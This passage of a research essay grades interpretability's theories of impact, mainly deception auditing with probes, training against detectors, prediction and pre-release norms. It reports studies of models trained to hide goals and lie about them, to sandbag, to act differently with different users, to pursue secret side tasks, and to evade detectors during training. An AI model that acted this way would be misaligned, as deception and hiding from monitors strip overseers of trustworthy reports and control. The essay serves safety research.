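None of the four has a date, so no result so far could have contradicted them, and as forecasts they are all "not scorable". A grader can still check whether each has come true by late 2026, so the verdict on delivery can be "met", "partly met" or "not yet", but not "failed".

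### Theory 2: better prediction of future systems

In March 2022, Nanda wrote that interpretability might reveal how AI systems work and "how they change with scale, analogous to scientific laws", which would let people "better extrapolate from current systems to future systems". His example was induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form during a short stretch of training when the model suddenly improves.

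On the strict reading, someone must have used a mechanistic finding to publish a correct forecast about a model that did not yet exist, and that forecast must have been better than one made by extending the trend in test scores. On the charitable reading, a mechanistic finding about one model need only have also held for a larger or later one.

The strict verdict is "not yet". Segerie knew of no reliable forecasts of this kind when he reviewed his essay. Nanda's example does not supply one, because anyone who tracks a model's performance during training can see the sudden improvement without looking inside it, and induction heads help to explain the improvement afterwards.

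The charitable verdict is "partly met". SAEs worked on a one-layer model and later on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic had said beforehand that the next main obstacle was engineering. But Anthropic was forecasting whether a research tool would keep working, not what larger models would do.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project that came closer to explaining how models change. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When given the "Wait", the base model corrected itself fairly well. This suggested that the base model already had the skill and that training had mostly taught the model when to use it. The researchers then built a hybrid in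 which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only controlled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

So far this finding explains two models that already existed, though someone could turn it into a forecast about the next reasoning model. The researchers designed the hybrid test after forming their hypothesis. The same post, which Nanda co-wrote, says that when researchers study a model far from future systems, "most insights are not directly useful" and mainly show which methods work. This undercuts most of theory 2. A grader who requires forecasts of model behavior would give "not yet" on both readings.

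### Theory 4: auditing for deception

Nanda wrote that "we may be able [to] detect deception in a model". He considered this much easier than a full audit, and thought it might take only "the ability to look at random bits of the model and identify circuits/features". On the strict reading, researchers have to identify features or circuits in a frontier model that reveal deception nobody planted and other methods had missed. On the charitable reading, some method of examining a model's internals only has to be able to reveal lies that aren't apparent from its words.

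The best evidence for the charitable reading is from October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. A reader could spot the lies in this training data from the rest of the conversation or from common knowledge. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that no reader could spot, told by eight model organisms that were each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A model without the goal could truthfully make the same denial, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell whether the denial is a lie.

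On five of the eight models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the eighth, which was trained to underperform at maths. Earlier in 2026, Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the evidence can change quickly.

However, a simple baseline that requires no access to activations did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The baseline's median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

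Probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring AI agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary job and instructions to carry out a secret side task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe scored 0.987 and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps towards the side task than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model. The monitors could not read the agent's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. The researchers left it out because future models may not reason readably, but a grader judging today's systems should note that the comparison therefore lacked a stronger baseline.

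A detector can also be weak despite a high AUROC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims scored 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and, for simplicity, that these rates apply to whole transcripts. At the 2% setting, the probe would catch about 6 of the 10 and raise about 20 false alarms, so 22% of its alarms would be correct. At the 1% setting, it would catch about 2 and raise about 10 false alarms, so the stricter threshold would lower the share of correct alarms to 16%. The probe also read the activations of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced. It could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text but not what Gemini believed.

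The strict verdict is "not yet". Auditors would need to find deception that arises without instructions, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether findings about instructed deception apply to it. One of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* illustrates another difficulty. It steered paying business customers towards a fictional company's products but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The paper suggests that the character the model adopts with free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would probably miss the problem.

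The programme's own contribution is modest. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", describing them as simple and boring but effective. Probes are older than mechanistic interpretability, and one of the best probe designs in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer that can flag a lie without anyone understanding how. A grader who thinks probes explain nothing, and so don't count as interpretability, could reject this evidence. The charitable verdict would then depend on natural language autoencoders, which help auditors find a planted objective, though audits using them still usually fail. A more generous grader might count the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit towards the strict reading, since nobody planted the model's tendency to behave better when it suspected a test.

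### Theory 9: interpretability tools in the loss function

The loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Nanda's entry proposes to "directly put an interpretability tool into the training loop" so that the model learns to do things in an aligned way. If a detector D scores a model's activations h for signs of deception, the new loss could be

L = L(task) + λD(h),

where λ determines how heavily training penalises detected deception. Training can reduce D(h) by making the model more honest or, as in Hubinger's gold-coin example, by hiding the problem from the detector. The second outcome is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

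Nanda gave two versions of the idea, which work well as the two readings. In the ambitious version, the tool is "so good that it can't be Goodharted". In the other, a model could fool the tool, but doing so is hard enough that training tends to favour aligned thinking.

The ambitious version is "not scorable". A tool that wasn't fooled in a hundred training runs might be fooled in the next, so no test could prove that it can't be fooled. One tool's failure wouldn't settle the question either, because a better tool might still exist.

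The less ambitious version is "partly met", though the evidence is thin. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who also worked on *Telling FIBS*, published "Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion" in 2025. As the title indicates, this kind of training can produce either result.

In a project that DeepMind's team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang developed a related method that does not reward the model for a good score on a detector. They wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example, without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they found they could do this by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This could, for example, prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Interpretability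 tools directly improved training in this project, but the researchers did not add them to the loss function, so a grader who read the aim literally would give no credit.

Nanda himself was sceptical of this theory in 2022. He thought that training against the tool would break it, and preferred to keep it for audits. He argued that a model normally gets no feedback during training on how it represents its thoughts, so even a sophisticated deceiver might not know how to hide them. Others in his discussion group thought that including the tool in the loss function could steer training away from deception before any model became good enough to fool it. Cundy and Gleave's title is compatible with both views. A wider survey of research on training against detectors could change this verdict in either direction.

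### Theory 10: norm setting

Nanda claimed that if interpretability became easier, people might come to see interpreting a system before its release as "part of doing due diligence". On the strict reading, this means that people outside the companies expect it of every leading developer and would hold it against one that skipped it. On the charitable reading, it means that at least one leading developer routinely does it.

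A charitable scorer would mark this aim "met", because Anthropic has used interpretability in the audits behind all its recent system cards. But Anthropic also develops many of the methods, and a company's use of its own tools is weak evidence of a norm that binds others.

The strict verdict is "not yet". Google DeepMind's interpretability team contributed to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, but the work it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* consisted of searching transcripts from the model's training. The team found some awareness of testing and a few oddities, including a passage in which the model wrote that its trust in reality was fading. Such searches are useful checks, but they do not require looking at the model's activations.

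Some researchers are trying to create a similar expectation. Hollinsworth and colleagues "strongly recommend" that developers use probes to monitor any potentially risky model they deploy, and call current monitoring inadequate. This suggests that the practice is not yet standard, and the recommendation covers monitoring in use rather than checks before release. A survey of regulators, customers and rival companies would be better evidence and might change the verdict.

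### The verdicts side by side

| Theory | Strict reading | Charitable reading | Evidence level | Against baselines | Programme's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Prediction | Not yet | Partly met | 4, for a forecast about a tool | Not assessed | Large |
| 4. Deception | Not yet | Met | 3, for hidden goals | Better than monitors of actions, level with the model's own answers | Modest |
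| 9. Loss function | Not scorable | Partly met | About 3 | Not assessed | Large, but outside the loss function |
| 10. Norms | Not yet | Met | 7, at one company | Not assessed | Large |

"Not assessed" means the evidence above does not settle the question. It should not count against a theory. For theory 4, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an auditing agent did best with tools that do not use a model's internals, so the comparison with baselines also depends on the task.

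None of the four theories meets its strict reading, but each at least partly meets its charitable one. The verdict therefore depends more on the choice of reading than on the choice of theory.

Segerie's claims about the same two theories fare similarly. His undated claim that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach is also "not scorable" as a forecast. The results on hidden goals contradict him if he meant that no such method could find any hidden deception, but he is still right if he meant that none could provide an audit a company could rely on before releasing a model. His later claim that auditing is currently simpler without interpretability has mixed support. The AuditBench results favour it, but probes, once trained, take far less compute to run than text monitors.

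### Nanda's own review

In his later review beneath *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda stood by his general point that interpretability can help in many ways, without grading the entries one by one. The charitable verdicts support this point. But such a general point is much easier to satisfy than any single entry, and it would still hold if most entries failed.

Nanda also wrote that he went back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day or simply do good science. Either way, he preferred having several theories in mind to "carefully back-chaining from a specific and fragile theory of change". Back-chaining means reasoning backward from a desired outcome. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah questioned this kind of reasoning in their replies to Segerie, and Nanda largely agreed with them.

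Theory 4 supports his view. A team that had planned backwards from the theory's 2022 wording would have spent years identifying circuits in random parts of models. The best results so far came from probes and large sets of labelled examples. A team that had kept several routes in mind could have switched to these methods sooner.

On the other hand, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that focused projects start from a theory of change. When the DeepMind team searched Gemini's training transcripts without a clear purpose, it found the work "much less productive". The two positions are compatible if a team is willing to change its long-term plan but decides before each project what would count as success, which is all that scoring requires.

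### What advance commitment does

Psychology has good evidence on what happens when researchers commit to a plan in advance. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

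A simple model helps to show how odd the 96% is. If a share t of the hypotheses are true, studies detect a true effect with probability w, and false hypotheses pass the test 5% of the time, the share of positive results should be

tw + 0.05(1 − t).

With w at 80%, a positive-result rate of 44% would mean that about 52% of the hypotheses were true. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% without selective reporting, psychologists would have to run extremely sensitive studies and test hypotheses that were almost all true. Selective reporting is a more likely explanation for much of the gap between 44% and 96%, though researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

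*Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons that found smaller gaps (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Both included ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but no journal has promised to publish the results. A journal's promise to publish may therefore matter as well as the plan, although the studies differ in other ways.

These findings transfer only in part to interpretability. They apply well to a test with a stated hypothesis, such as whether an SAE probe will beat a linear one. They offer little guidance for a project that begins with a question like "What is this model's assistant character?", because its researchers cannot yet name a hypothesis or a method of analysis. A Registered Report also protects researchers, since the journal will publish a negative result, while a company that misses a public goal has no such protection. A lower share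 of positive results shows that the reporting is more honest, but not that the research is more useful.

### Timid goals, lost candour and gamed targets

People who know they will be graded may choose goals they are sure to reach. Anthropic's preference for achievable roadmap goals shows that this worry is realistic. The evidence on Registered Reports is somewhat reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two kinds equally novel and creative, and the Registered Reports much more rigorous. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria. But the reviewers saw only finished papers, so the study cannot measure how many bold projects were never proposed.

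A better protection is to ask outsiders, before work starts, how likely a team is to meet each goal, and to publish their estimate beside the verdict. Readers would then give a team little credit for meeting a goal that outsiders thought 95% likely, and would think no worse of a team for missing one that outsiders thought 10% likely.

Scoring could also make researchers less open. If Nanda had expected a formal grade on every line of his quickly written list, he might not have posted it, and the field would have lost a useful document. For this reason, the verdicts above apply to the theories and not to Nanda's skill as a forecaster. He was collecting arguments he had heard, some of which he doubted. Authors can help by labelling each statement as a forecast, an aim or an idea, and graders should never treat an idea as a broken promise. Funders could borrow from Registered Reports by promising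 not to cut a team's funding merely because it honestly reports a miss.

Goodhart's law applies to researchers as well as to models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team recommends regularly looking for ways a method could pass a test without meeting the real goal, and trying the method on different data. Hollinsworth and colleagues did the latter by training probes on lies that are evident from the transcript and testing them on lies that are not.

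Small choices also give teams room to game the score. The same researchers asked the agents one follow-up question on SHADE-Arena and a more specific one on the other benchmark, BashArena, where long tasks otherwise caused false alarms. They disclosed this, and the wording changed the SHADE-Arena results very little on the larger Qwen models. But a team that chose its questions after seeing which ones scored best would get an inflated score. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. A grader could go further and keep some test cases secret until the team had submitted its final method.

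### Checkpoints for open-ended work

Even if researchers can't predict what they will discover, they can write down the question, the budget, a stopping date and the sign of progress they hope to see by then before they start. They should also name someone outside the project to help decide whether that sign has appeared. DeepMind's team follows similar rules. Its researchers step back every few days to ask whether they have found anything interesting. If the time runs out without a convincing test of their ideas, the team recommends extending only once and setting a limit on the extension.

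The limit of one extension is a compromise between saving effort and keeping good projects. Suppose that one exploratory project in five is worth continuing, that such a project shows a sign of progress by its checkpoint 70% of the time, and that a dead end appears to show one 20% of the time. A project with no sign of progress then has about a 9% chance of being worthwhile. Stopping all such projects would save a lot of effort but lose 30% of the good ones. If the odds were the same in a second period, one extension would reduce that loss to 9%, but 70% of all projects would need the extension. A project that still showed no progress after it would have only about a 3% chance of being worthwhile.

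How soon a project should have its first checkpoint varies. Two weeks would have been too short for the Anthropic-supervised project on the assistant character, which took a month or two to find anything. A team with rare access to new models could reasonably set its first checkpoint at three months, as long as it chose that date before starting.

A whole research programme can have checkpoints too. For theory 2, a team could promise to publish, by the end of 2027, five predictions about its company's next model, each based on a mechanistic finding. It would publish them alongside predictions based only on trends in test scores. If the mechanistic predictions turned out no more accurate, the team would stop citing better prediction as a reason to fund its work, though it could still study the same questions out of curiosity.
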